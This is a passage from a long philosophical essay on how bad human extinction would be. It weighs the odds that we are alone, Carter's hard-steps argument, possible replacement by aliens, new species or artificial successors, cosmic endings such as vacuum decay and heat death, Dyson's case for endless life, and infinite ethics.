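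The result changes so much because a few low factors can make the product tiny. If all nine were 0.05, for instance, we should expect only 0.2 civilisations in the galaxy, and it would probably be empty.

Sandberg and colleagues then did this with the real equation, drawing each factor at random from other researchers' published guesses. They got a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. With their own, wider ranges, the chances were 52% and 38%. Those ranges gave an average of 27 million civilisations in a galaxy like ours but a median of only 0.32, because a few very optimistic combinations pulled the average up.

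They also worked out how these chances change once we take into account that nobody has found any aliens. The answer depends on which evidence we use:

| Evidence | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation found around 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within about 60 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide civilisation in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
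| No civilisation has ever spread to our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

We have learned very little from listening for signals so far, because astronomers have searched so few stars. The last row has a much larger effect, but it assumes that civilisations can spread between stars and that we would notice if they had. Someone who thinks interstellar travel is impossible has reason to stay closer to the top of the table.

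Most of the uncertainty is about how often life begins, for which Sandberg and colleagues allowed errors of 50 orders of magnitude or more. Even when they set every other factor to the most optimistic value in the literature, they got a 32% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. They stress that these figures reflect how little we know, so a good theory of how life began could change them drastically.

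The equation also counts only civilisations that we could detect. It leaves out planets whose inhabitants have minds but no radios, such as animals like whales or people who write poetry, though these planets would contain plenty of value. So the chance that Earth has all the minds in the universe is lower than the table suggests. It may not be much lower, because the main reason for expecting an empty universe is that life may hardly ever start, which would make these planets rare too.

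A reader of Kahane's blog post objected, correctly, that people could never discover they were alone, because they would have to search the entire universe. But a substantial chance of being alone is enough to make the question matter, just as people insure their houses without knowing whether there will be a fire.

### Hard steps or late openings

Even if life starts easily, intelligence may rarely follow. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that intelligence is extremely unlikely to evolve, based on a coincidence in timing. Humans appeared about 5 billion years after the Earth formed, and the Sun's main lifetime is about 10 billion years. These two periods have no obvious connection, so their similarity needs an explanation.

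Carter considered how long intelligence would typically take to evolve on a planet like ours:

- **Much less than 10 billion years.** We should then have appeared much earlier.
- **About 10 billion years.** This would be an odd coincidence, since biology and the physics of stars have little to do with each other.
- **Much more than 10 billion years.** Intelligence would then almost never evolve in time. But wherever it did, it would have had to beat the deadline, and it would probably have done so late.

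Carter chose the last answer. He suggested that evolution had to pass one or two *hard steps*, each of which would normally take longer than the Sun's lifetime. Later writers have proposed more. Five common candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that produces oxygen, complex cells, animals, and human beings.

If intelligence requires five hard steps, and each takes on average ten times as long as a planet stays habitable, only about 1 planet in 13 million would complete all five in time. On about three-quarters of those planets, the last step would happen in the final quarter of the habitable period. That resembles our situation, because models now suggest that Earth's biosphere will last only another 1.0 to 1.9 billion years.

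Mills and colleagues suggest instead that we may have arrived late because Earth couldn't support us earlier. People can't live permanently in air with less than about 53% of today's oxygen, and the atmosphere has reliably had that much for only the last 400 million years or so, about 9% of the planet's history. Complex cells and animals also needed oxygen, though less of it. If each evolutionary step happened fairly soon after conditions allowed it, none of them had to be improbable.

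One objection is that each of the five candidates seems to have happened only once, as we would expect of very unlikely events. Mills and colleagues give other reasons why a likely event might look unique. Earlier versions may have died out without leaving fossils. The first species to succeed may also have taken all the space, or changed the planet so that no others could follow. For example, life probably began without oxygen and then filled the air with it.

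Biologists long thought that complex cells had only once turned a captured bacterium into a permanent organ for photosynthesis, more than a billion years ago. Then they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would have guessed that this had happened twice.

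This undermines Carter's argument more than it supports the opposite conclusion. If a step could look unique without being unlikely, its uniqueness is only weak evidence that it was hard, but it could still have been hard. The changes in the Earth's atmosphere may also have been lucky. On a planet with different rocks, oxygen might build up too slowly or not at all. Mills and colleagues acknowledge this and say they haven't refuted the hard-steps model. They suggest testing it by looking at the air of other planets. If their view is right, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on older Earth-like worlds.

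### Possible signs of life

No one has confirmed a sign of life beyond Earth, though astronomers have found two much-discussed candidates. One is a rock that NASA's Perseverance rover sampled in an ancient Martian riverbed. According to NASA JPL's *NASA Says Mars Rover Discovered Potential Biosignature Last Year* (2025), it was still the mission's best candidate for signs of ancient microbes after a year of scientific scrutiny. Inyama (2026) reports in *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock* that the rover has also found organic carbon on a rock. Either life or ordinary chemistry could have produced the carbon, and scientists can't tell which until someone brings samples back to Earth.

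The other candidate is K2-18b, a planet 124 light years away. Astronomers led by the University of Cambridge reported signs of dimethyl sulfide (DMS), dimethyl disulfide (DMDS) or both, gases that only living things produce on Earth. The New York Times (2025) then reported that a NASA-led team had found no strong evidence for DMS in new observations, and thought that chemistry without life might produce it anyway. *Insufficient evidence for DMS and DMDS in the atmosphere of K2-18 b* (2025) jointly analyzed data from three of the James Webb telescope's instruments and found too little evidence for either gas.

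Microbes on Mars would not be minds, and few people would feel less alone because of them. But if life had started twice around one star, it would probably be common, and most of the case for an empty universe would disappear. (Scientists would first have to rule out that a meteorite had carried life from one planet to the other.)

Discovering life elsewhere could also be bad news about our own future. The economist Robin Hanson proposed that there must be a *Great Filter*, at least one very unlikely step between dead matter and a civilisation that fills the galaxy. If the start of life isn't that step, the filter is more likely to lie ahead of us, perhaps because civilisations destroy themselves. So far, our failure to detect other civilisations is only weak evidence that it does. When Sandberg and colleagues took this failure into account, their median estimate of how often life starts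 fell by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, but their estimate of how long civilisations last fell by no more than half.

### Whether intelligence would evolve here again

Diderot expected human beings to come back after several million years. Few biologists would expect the same species to return, but another species intelligent enough to build telescopes might evolve.

The astrophysicist Charles Lineweaver doubts that evolution tends to produce human-like intelligence. He points to a natural experiment in which continental drift isolated Australia, Madagascar, New Zealand and South America for tens of millions of years, and nothing like human intelligence evolved on any of them. He thinks people see a trend towards big brains in the history of life because they happen to have big brains, just as elephants studying the same history might see a trend towards long noses.

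On the other side, Mills and colleagues note that crows and octopuses use tools, and that the last common ancestor of octopuses and mammals was presumably a tiny, unintelligent worm. Some kind of intelligence has therefore evolved more than once. Human-like intelligence might also have evolved more than once, among our extinct relatives, before our species took over. If our presence prevents another species from taking our place, our extinction would remove that obstacle.

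Octopuses have never developed technology like radio. Of the known species other than our own, Neanderthals came closest, but they were so closely related to us that they are weak evidence about whether intelligence would arise from a different starting point.

Whether another technological species would evolve on Earth also depends on how much time is left. The Sun is slowly getting brighter, and it will eventually overheat the Earth or leave plants without enough carbon dioxide. If the biosphere has another billion years, and animals would produce a technological species once every 500 million years on average, the chance of at least one more is about 86%. If they would do so once every 10 billion years, it is about 10%. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, because it has happened only once, and we could only find ourselves on a planet where it had happened.

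Whether other minds would take our place also depends on what kills us. A plague that affected only humans would leave chimpanzees, whose ancestors split from ours just a few million years ago. A catastrophe that left only microbes would be far worse, since life had existed for about 3 billion years before the first animals appeared. Animals might evolve faster the second time because the air already contains oxygen, but a billion years could still be too short.

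### How the expected loss changes

On Torres's equivalence view, how bad extinction would be doesn't depend on whether other minds exist or would replace us. But for someone who cares about the lost future, a replacement could make up for some of it.

Value counts as a replacement only if it would exist because we had gone. Aliens who would settle the planets we had left empty might make up for our loss, but aliens who would live happily in another galaxy whether or not we survived would not. One reader of Kahane's post pointed out that the universe's accelerating expansion puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach. Any minds there would add to the value of the universe, but they could not take our place.

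Suppose that the future humans would have if they survived is worth 100. The expected loss from extinction is then:

100 − (chance of being replaced × value of the replacement)

The figures below are invented, and they treat the two ways of being replaced as independent. In the third row, for example, the chance that nobody replaces us is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the chance of a replacement is 0.6.

| Chance that aliens would replace us | Chance that a new species on Earth would | Value of the replacement | Expected loss |
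|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | – | 100 |
| 0% | 20% | 100 | 80 |
| 50% | 20% | 100 | 40 |
| 90% | 20% | 100 | 8 |
| 50% | 20% | 50 | 70 |
| 50% | 20% | −100 | 160 |

A very likely and equally good replacement would remove most of the loss, but the remaining 8% of a future containing 10¹⁶ lives is still 800 trillion lives. The last row shows that extinction could be even worse than if nothing replaced us, because our successors might fill the galaxy with misery that our survival would have prevented.

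Sandberg and colleagues estimate a 39% to 85% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. If there is also a 20% chance that intelligence would evolve again on Earth, and no civilisation arises later on another planet, the chance that human extinction would end all civilisation in the observable universe is between 31% and 68%. So even someone who expects there to be many other civilisations has reason to take this possibility seriously.

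### Artificial successors

People might also make their own replacements, and the philosopher Derek Shiller has defended doing so deliberately. He argues that we have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if we can do so at comparatively little sacrifice. He concludes that if we could one day design artificial beings whose lives would go far better than human lives do, we should arrange for our own extinction so that the planet's resources could go to them.

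This follows fairly naturally from the total view. If the same amount of energy could support either one happy person or ten happier machines, supporting the machines would produce more total wellbeing. The argument is much weaker on a person-affecting view, because the machines would lose nothing if nobody created them. Frick would object that humanity is worth preserving for its own sake, and Finneron-Burns would object that we have a special attachment to our own kind.

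Even on the total view, it isn't clear why humans would have to disappear completely. If the successors could use the resources of other planets, they would lose almost nothing by leaving the Earth to humans.

A more basic worry is that the successors might not experience anything. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a future society full of technological marvels in which nobody is conscious, and compared it to a Disneyland without children. Such a society could write symphonies and send out probes, and an alien astronomer would struggle to tell it from a flourishing civilisation. But if only conscious beings matter, the universe would have lost as much as if an asteroid had wiped out humanity.

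Suppose the artificial beings' future would be worth twice as much as ours if they were conscious and nothing if they weren't. Replacing us would then have a higher expected value if we were more than 50% sure that they were conscious. Many people would think it reckless to risk everything at those odds. We could also wait until we understood consciousness better before making a decision that nobody could undo.

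### Some minds, or what we value

Our successors, whatever their origin, could be conscious and still care about nothing we would recognise as worthwhile. If Yudkowsky is right that value is fragile, most possible minds would be poor replacements for us. On the total view, though, any satisfaction they felt would still have some value.

Most of what makes human life valuable could exist again in successors that don't closely resemble us. For example, a species descended from octopuses might communicate by changing the patterns on its skin, and have friendships, jokes and a long tradition of poetry, none of which a human could follow. But it couldn't bring back things that are valuable partly because they are ours, such as particular languages and traditions and the projects that people had left unfinished.

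Kahane similarly thinks it is good for the universe that it contains beings like us, but not especially important that those beings are human. Other creatures as good as us, or much better, could have evolved instead. But now that we exist, he argues, we would be hard to replace if life is rare.

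## What the end or the infinity of the universe would change

Even the best possible successors would only postpone the loss if the universe became unable to support minds. Physicists expect this to happen eventually and can't rule out that it will happen without warning. But some also think the universe is infinite. In that case there may always be value somewhere, but it becomes hard to explain why losing any of it is bad.

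### Heat death and vacuum decay

The usual forecast is *heat death*, a state in which energy has spread out so evenly that nothing can use it. Freeman Dyson (1979), in *Time without end*, estimated when the main stages would come in a universe that expands for ever:

| What happens | Years from now |
|---|---|
| The longest-lived stars burn out and cool | 10¹⁴ |
| Passing stars pull planets away from their suns | 10¹⁵ |
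| Most stars drift out of their galaxies | 10¹⁹ |
| Black holes as heavy as the Sun evaporate | 10⁶⁴ |
| All remaining matter turns to iron | 10¹⁵⁰⁰ |

These figures assume that protons never decay. If they do, all matter will eventually dissolve into radiation.

*Vacuum decay* could come much sooner. Empty space has a certain energy, and nobody knows whether it could have less. If it could, a single point might drop to the lower state, and the change would spread outwards at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. We would have almost no warning, because light from the disaster would arrive only just ahead of it. If a plague killed us, intelligence might evolve again on Earth, or a neighbouring civilisation might settle here, but vacuum decay would destroy the planet and any such neighbours too.

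Vacuum decay might not destroy everything. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000), calculate that if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating at a constant rate, a signal we send today will never reach anything more than about 18 billion light years away. Vacuum decay can't travel faster than light, so if it started here, any minds beyond that distance would be safe.

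### How often such catastrophes could happen

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argue in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that the Earth's survival for more than four billion years shouldn't reassure us, because nobody can observe that their own planet has been destroyed. Even if vacuum decay typically sterilised a region of space every 10,000 years, anyone wondering about it would live in a region that had so far escaped it.

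We can look for signs of most disasters elsewhere. Nothing has turned Mercury or Neptune into a black hole, for example. But we can't see vacuum decay until it reaches us, so Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation as evidence instead. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, and many habitable planets are probably older. If vacuum decay were common, few regions would survive long enough to form planets as late as ours, and nearly all observers would live on early ones.

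If decay happens at random, once every τ years on average, a region's chance of surviving for t years is e^(−t/τ). For a planet to form 4.1 billion years before the Earth did, its region had to survive 4.1 billion fewer years than the Earth's. If τ is 1 billion years, the older planet's region was about 60 times as likely to survive long enough (e^4.1 ≈ 60). If τ is 10 billion years, it was only 1.5 times as likely.

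Tegmark and Bostrom estimated how often catastrophes destroy or permanently sterilize a planet, using estimates of how many habitable planets formed at each date. They found that if the average time between such catastrophes were less than 1.1 billion years, there would be less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding ourselves on a planet that formed as late as the Earth. They concluded that these catastrophes happen at most about once every billion years.

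In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, the physicist Adrian Kent found a mistake in the first version of their paper. An asteroid can only destroy a planet that already exists, so frequent asteroid strikes wouldn't make late planets rarer compared with early ones. Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent in the revised paper and apply the argument from the Earth's age only to vacuum decay, which would ruin a region whether or not it had planets yet.

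An upper limit of once every billion years on the rate of vacuum decay means a chance of at most 1 in 10 million per century, far below the risks that people pose to themselves. The true rate may be lower, but if it were anywhere near this limit, vacuum decay would almost certainly end everything here long before the last stars burned out.

Tegmark and Bostrom also applied their limit to particle accelerators, which some people feared might set off vacuum decay. They reasoned that similar collisions happen in nature at least 1,000 times as often, so the risk from accelerators is at most 1 in a trillion per year, which they called reassuringly small. Kent disagreed, partly because vacuum decay would also prevent all future generations from existing. The expected loss depends on whether we count future lives. A 1 in a trillion annual risk to the 6 billion people then alive is an expected loss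 of 0.006 lives a year. If we add 10¹⁶ future lives, it is 10,000 lives a year.

*Is Our Universe Likely to Decay within 20 Billion Years?* argues that vacuum decay is more likely than not to destroy the universe within 19 billion years. If the universe lasted for ever, random fluctuations in empty space would eventually produce far more observers than evolution did, and nearly all of them would have disordered experiences. Our experiences are orderly, so the paper concludes that the universe probably won't last long enough for this to happen. This is compatible with Tegmark and Bostrom's limit. But the argument assumes that we should expect to be typical of all the observers there will ever be, and its conclusion is odd enough to cast doubt on that assumption.

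### Dyson's argument that life could last for ever

Dyson didn't think that heat death had to be the end of life. Any civilisation has a finite supply of energy, but he argued that this could pay for infinitely many thoughts if later thoughts kept getting cheaper:

1. Consciousness depends on how a thing is organised and not on what it is made of. (Dyson called this a working hypothesis.) So minds could exist in something much colder than flesh, such as a computer or a cloud of dust.
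2. A colder mind is slower but more efficient. At half the temperature it has half as many thoughts per second and uses a quarter of the power, so each thought costs half as much energy.
3. Very cold objects are bad at getting rid of heat. Below a certain temperature, a mind that stayed awake would overheat.
4. So minds should hibernate for longer and longer periods, and go on shedding heat while they sleep.

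Suppose that a mind's temperature and the share of time it spends awake both fall in proportion to t⁻ᵖ, where t is the age of the universe. The number of thoughts then grows as the integral of t⁻²ᵖ, which is infinite if p is at most 1/2. The energy used grows as the integral of t⁻³ᵖ, which is finite if p is more than 1/3. Any p between the two works, and Dyson chose 3/8. His formulas then give the following, starting from a body at 300 K (about room temperature):

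| Age of the universe, compared with now | Temperature of the mind | Time awake | Moments of experience from now until then | Energy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ times | 9.5 K | 3% | About 10¹⁹ | 32% |
| 10⁸ times | 0.3 K | 0.1% | About 10²⁰ | 10% |
| 10¹⁶ times | 0.0003 K | 0.0001% | About 10²² | 1% |

Dyson calculated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could live for ever on about as much energy as the Sun gives off in eight hours. The society would never quite use up that energy, and its experiences would keep accumulating.

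Krauss and Starkman raised several objections. The sleepers need an alarm clock to wake them, but every alarm clock eventually fails, and nobody will be awake to repair it. A finite system also has only finitely many possible states, so it has to erase old memories to make room for new ones, which takes energy. Finally, if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating at a constant rate, space itself has an extremely low minimum temperature. Once minds reach it, they can't reduce the energy each thought takes any further, so a finite supply of energy allows only a finite number of thoughts.

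Dyson (2001), in *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, replied that both sides might be right. He conceded that life can't last forever if it stores information digitally, in a fixed set of states. But a cloud of dust grains stores information in the grains' positions and movements, and gains possible states as it spreads out. This answers the objection about finite states, but a cloud would still face the minimum temperature. *The Beginning and the End* cites Dyson himself as saying that his plan fails if the acceleration continues.

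Freese and Kinney, in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* (2002), showed that this depends on what causes the acceleration. If the cause is a *cosmological constant*, an energy of empty space that never changes, the minimum temperature is permanent. If the energy thins out as space expands, the minimum can fall quickly enough for Dyson's strategy to work. They added that an immortal mind would still have a finite memory while the expansion accelerates, so it would presumably have to forget its past or repeat itself. On the total view, each repetition of a happy day would add value, but someone like Knutzen, who cares about progress, would see much less point in repeating it.

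### What dark energy seems to be doing

Physicists call whatever is speeding up the universe's expansion *dark energy*, and most have assumed that it is constant. In March 2025, scientists using the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which is mapping almost 50 million galaxies, reported signs that it is getting weaker.

The strength of this evidence depends on which catalogue of exploding stars astronomers combine with DESI's map. According to *The Status of Single Scalar Field Dark Energy* (2026), it was originally between 2.8 and 4.2 *sigma*. Sigma measures how unlikely it is that chance alone would produce such a result, and physicists usually want 5 before they claim a discovery. *Closure of averaged Einstein equations by DESI data* (2026) reports that recalibrating one catalogue lowers its figure from 4.2 to 3.2, which raises the probability of a chance result from roughly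 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 700. *SPT-3G D1* (2026) finds that two of the three main catalogues now give less than 3.

But *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (Lea, 2026) describes a newer supernova catalogue that also suggests dark energy is changing. *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that the final results of another large survey don't quite fit the standard theory either. Experts disagree sharply about DESI's result. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) quotes the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans as "very convinced" by it, while the cosmologist George Efstathiou is confident that the team has misinterpreted it.

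Weakening dark energy would not necessarily be good news for Dyson:

| Dark energy | Future of the universe | Could Dyson's strategy work? |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | Expands for ever, with a minimum temperature | No |
| Fades towards zero | Expands for ever and keeps getting colder | Perhaps, if his other assumptions hold |
| Falls below zero | Stops expanding and collapses in a "Big Crunch" | No |

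Dyson found that in a collapsing universe, life couldn't speed up fast enough to fit infinitely many experiences into the time left. (A rival idea, the omega-point theory, says that a collapsing universe could provide unlimited energy and computation.)

*Evolving dark energy after DESI* (Gialamas 2026) gives a 93.8% probability that dark energy's lowest possible value is negative, which would eventually make the universe collapse. That figure comes from one simple model and depends on the chosen data and starting assumptions, so it isn't the overall chance of a collapse. Schilling calls a Big Crunch a remote possibility, so endless expansion is still the most likely forecast, but it is quite uncertain whether that expansion would include a minimum temperature.

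Whether life must eventually end hardly matters for most practical purposes. Krauss and Starkman think that it must, but say the available energy could support beings like us for more than 10⁵⁰ years. That would leave room for far more than the 10¹⁶ lives in Bostrom's smallest estimate.

### Whether a certain end makes the present pointless

Some people think that any end, however distant, makes everything before it pointless. Kahane quotes the Christian philosopher William Lane Craig, who writes that if God doesn't exist, humanity will die out and so "it makes no ultimate difference whether it ever did exist". He also quotes an 1898 letter in which the novelist Joseph Conrad wrote that the fate of a humanity condemned to perish "is not worth troubling about". Conrad added that this fate would be an unendurable tragedy to anyone who took it to heart, since even a perfected humanity would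 end in "cold, darkness and silence".

Conrad's two reactions don't fit together very well. The end of humanity can be a tragedy only if it destroys something worthwhile, and in that case humanity seems worth troubling about while it lasts.

Craig's argument seems to rest on the assumption that something makes a difference only if it changes the final state of the universe. But three universes could all end up cold and empty even if one had contained billions of years of happy lives, another billions of years of torture, and the third no one at all. Because their final states would be identical, the assumption implies that it makes no difference which of them exists, and hardly anyone could believe that.

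Lasting for ever wouldn't help either, if nothing had value at the time. A pointless day followed by infinitely many pointless days still adds up to nothing:

0 + 0 + 0 + … = 0

Kahane replies that extinction can't take away intrinsic value that people have already realised. He says it would be better if humanity lasted longer, but only because there would then be more value.

He thinks that people who worry about leaving no trace confuse value with lasting effects. The philosopher Susan Wolf, for example, writes about our inability to make "a mark that will last forever". But curing a toothache is worth more than an astronaut's footprint on the Moon, even though the footprint may last for millions of years and the cure leaves no trace.

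Lasting effects can be valuable as a means. *Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations* concludes that no civilisation can survive for ever, but suggests that one might send messages to later civilisations, which could pass them on. Such a message would be worth sending if it helped or interested somebody, but not if nobody ever read it.

Craig is right about some activities, such as Scheffler's example of a long search for a cancer cure, which an early end would make futile. But an end 10⁵⁰ years from now gives nobody a reason to abandon that search or to stop enjoying a meal.

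### If every history happens infinitely often

An infinite universe raises almost the opposite worry, which is that nothing can ever be wholly lost. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin, in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* (2006), argue that everything physically possible happens infinitely often:

1. In nearly all models of the universe's early burst of expansion, it never stops everywhere at once, and regions like ours are infinitely large.
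2. An infinite space contains infinitely many separate regions of any given size.
3. Quantum mechanics allows only a finite number of different histories in a region of finite size over a finite time.
4. The regions develop independently, and every possible history has some chance of occurring in each.
5. So every possible history occurs in infinitely many regions, with probability 1.

Similarly, if someone tosses a coin for ever, a run of a hundred heads will happen again and again, even though it is extremely unlikely on any one try. Garriga and Vilenkin's *Many worlds in one* (2001) sets out the physics behind the argument, including the claim that the number of histories is finite. Nobody can observe the distant regions, so the conclusion is only as secure as the theory that predicts them.

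This resembles the old principle of plenitude, except that it doesn't imply that the universe is good. If the argument is right, there are infinitely many planets exactly like ours on which humanity flourishes for a billion years, and infinitely many on which it destroys itself next week or lives under permanent tyranny.

It may also be that most civilisations die young. Most people would belong to long-lived civilisations, if these were common, because they contain so many more people, and would be born late in them. We were born early. Suppose that short-lived civilisations contain 200 billion people each and long-lived ones 10¹⁶. Someone who began by thinking that half of all civilisations were long-lived should, on the reasoning of Knobe and colleagues, end up thinking that only about 1 in 50,000 are:

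(1 ÷ 10¹⁶) ÷ (1 ÷ 200 billion) = 1 in 50,000

This argument is controversial. It fails if we assume, as some philosophers do, that our own existence is evidence that the universe contains many observers.

### Why infinite value seems to make every act indifferent

If there are infinitely many happy people, the total amount of happiness is infinite, and no finite loss can reduce it:

∞ − 10¹⁶ = ∞

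On the total view, therefore, neither losing humanity's entire future nor torturing a million people would make the universe worse, and saving a child wouldn't make it better.

There are also infinitely many miserable people, which means that there may be no total at all. Suppose that every life is worth either +1 or −1, with infinitely many of each. If we add them in pairs, we get 0. If we count two good lives for every bad one, we never run out of either, and the total is infinite:

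(1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + … = 0

(1 + 1 − 1) + (1 + 1 − 1) + … = ∞

The problem remains even for someone who doubts that the universe is infinite. Suppose they think an infinite universe has only a 1% chance of being real, and that it would contain infinitely more good than bad. Then the expected value of every act is infinite, because 1% of infinity is still infinity.

Bostrom set out this problem in "Infinite Ethics" and argued that it threatens several popular moral theories with paralysis. He examined a range of repairs and found that they work only partly and have serious side effects.

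### Comparing outcomes person by person

One solution is to compare how each person fares instead of adding up totals. If the same people exist in two outcomes, and one is better for somebody and worse for nobody, that outcome is better. Rescuing a child is then an improvement, however many other children there are. When an act helps some people and harms others, we can add up those finite gains and losses and ignore everyone it doesn't affect. Knobe and colleagues mention a similar result, that people do the right thing if they increase the total happiness of a finite group and affect nobody else.

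The 10¹⁶ people who would live if humanity survived would never exist if it went extinct, so we can't say how they would fare in that case. We could treat never existing as a well-being of 0, which would make extinction as great a loss as it is on the total view. But people with a person-affecting view reject this assumption, so it doesn't settle their dispute with supporters of the total view.

An endless future would make it hard to compare the total value of different choices. Almost anything we do slightly changes which people are born later. If life lasts forever, a decision today could replace infinitely many people with infinitely many others, and the gains and losses would no longer be finite.

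### Comparing outcomes region by region

In 1997, Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed a way to compare outcomes that doesn't require the same people to exist in each. They add up the value inside a sphere around some point in each outcome, then keep enlarging the sphere. If one outcome contains more value in every sphere beyond a certain size, it is better. Once the sphere includes everywhere humanity would have reached, the outcome in which humanity survives always contains 10¹⁶ more lives, so extinction again counts as a great loss.

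A drawback of comparing value region by region is that it matters where people are. Suppose an endless corridor of rooms has one person in each, alternately happy (+1) and miserable (−1). The total for any even number of rooms, counted from the start, is 0. Everyone then changes rooms so that the repeating pattern becomes happy, happy, miserable, which is possible because there are infinitely many people of both kinds. The total for the first 300 rooms rises from 0 to 100, and it keeps growing as we count further. By this method the universe has become better without limit, though nobody is happier.

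This is hard to accept for anyone who agrees with Kahane that a pain is just as bad in a corner of the universe as at its centre.

The two repairs can give opposite answers. Suppose infinitely many immortal people live in bliss, and every day one of them moves permanently into agony, so that each person eventually does. At any moment only finitely many people are suffering and infinitely many are happy, so the world looks wonderful if we evaluate it moment by moment. But each person has a finite period of bliss followed by an eternity of agony, so the world looks terrible if we evaluate it person by person. The second verdict seems much more plausible, because suffering happens to people rather than to moments.

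In a 2018 thesis, *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, the philosopher Amanda Askell argued that no cleverer rule would avoid such problems. If the person-by-person principle and a few other plausible assumptions are right, then a great many pairs of infinite worlds can't be compared, meaning that neither world is better and they aren't equally good.

Bostrom also considered judging an act only by the changes it causes. This avoids paralysis when those changes are finite, but it gives up the idea that acts are right because they make the world as a whole better. It can also lead to what he called fanaticism, since even a one-in-a-trillion chance of helping bring about an endless happy future of Dyson's kind would outweigh saving any finite number of people for certain.

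### Whether extinction here would still be a great loss

Here is how the main ways of comparing outcomes treat two events in an infinite universe. "Average value" means the limit of the average over larger and larger regions, which no finite change can alter.

| Method | A child drowns | Humanity dies out |
|---|---|---|
| Total value | No worse | No worse |
| Average value | No worse | No worse |
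| Person by person | Worse | Depends on whether possible people count |
| Region by region | Worse | Far worse, if the future would be good |
| Only what the act changes | Worse | Far worse, if the future would be good |

The methods that make extinction unimportant in an infinite universe also make a child's death unimportant, which is a strong reason to reject them. Someone who still cares whether a child drowns can't dismiss humanity's extinction just because there are infinitely many other people.

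An infinite universe weakens some reasons for concern. Knobe and colleagues point out that if we wanted to save our civilisation because we thought it was the only one of its kind, that belief was mistaken. On their view, the universe also contains infinitely many copies of every painting that a collector believes to be unique. They ask whether literal uniqueness matters, or whether it is enough that no other copy exists within 10¹⁰⁰ parsecs (a parsec is about three light years). Cosmic significance in Kahane's sense would also vanish, because any finite amount of value is a negligible share of an infinite total.

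Other reasons remain as strong as before. Knobe and colleagues describe a father who runs to comfort his crying daughter. He may believe that infinitely many identical girls are crying too, but he cares about this one, and he can help her. The same is true of people who care about humanity because they are attached to it, or because future people here would have good lives. The distant copies would exist whether or not we died out, so they could not replace us.
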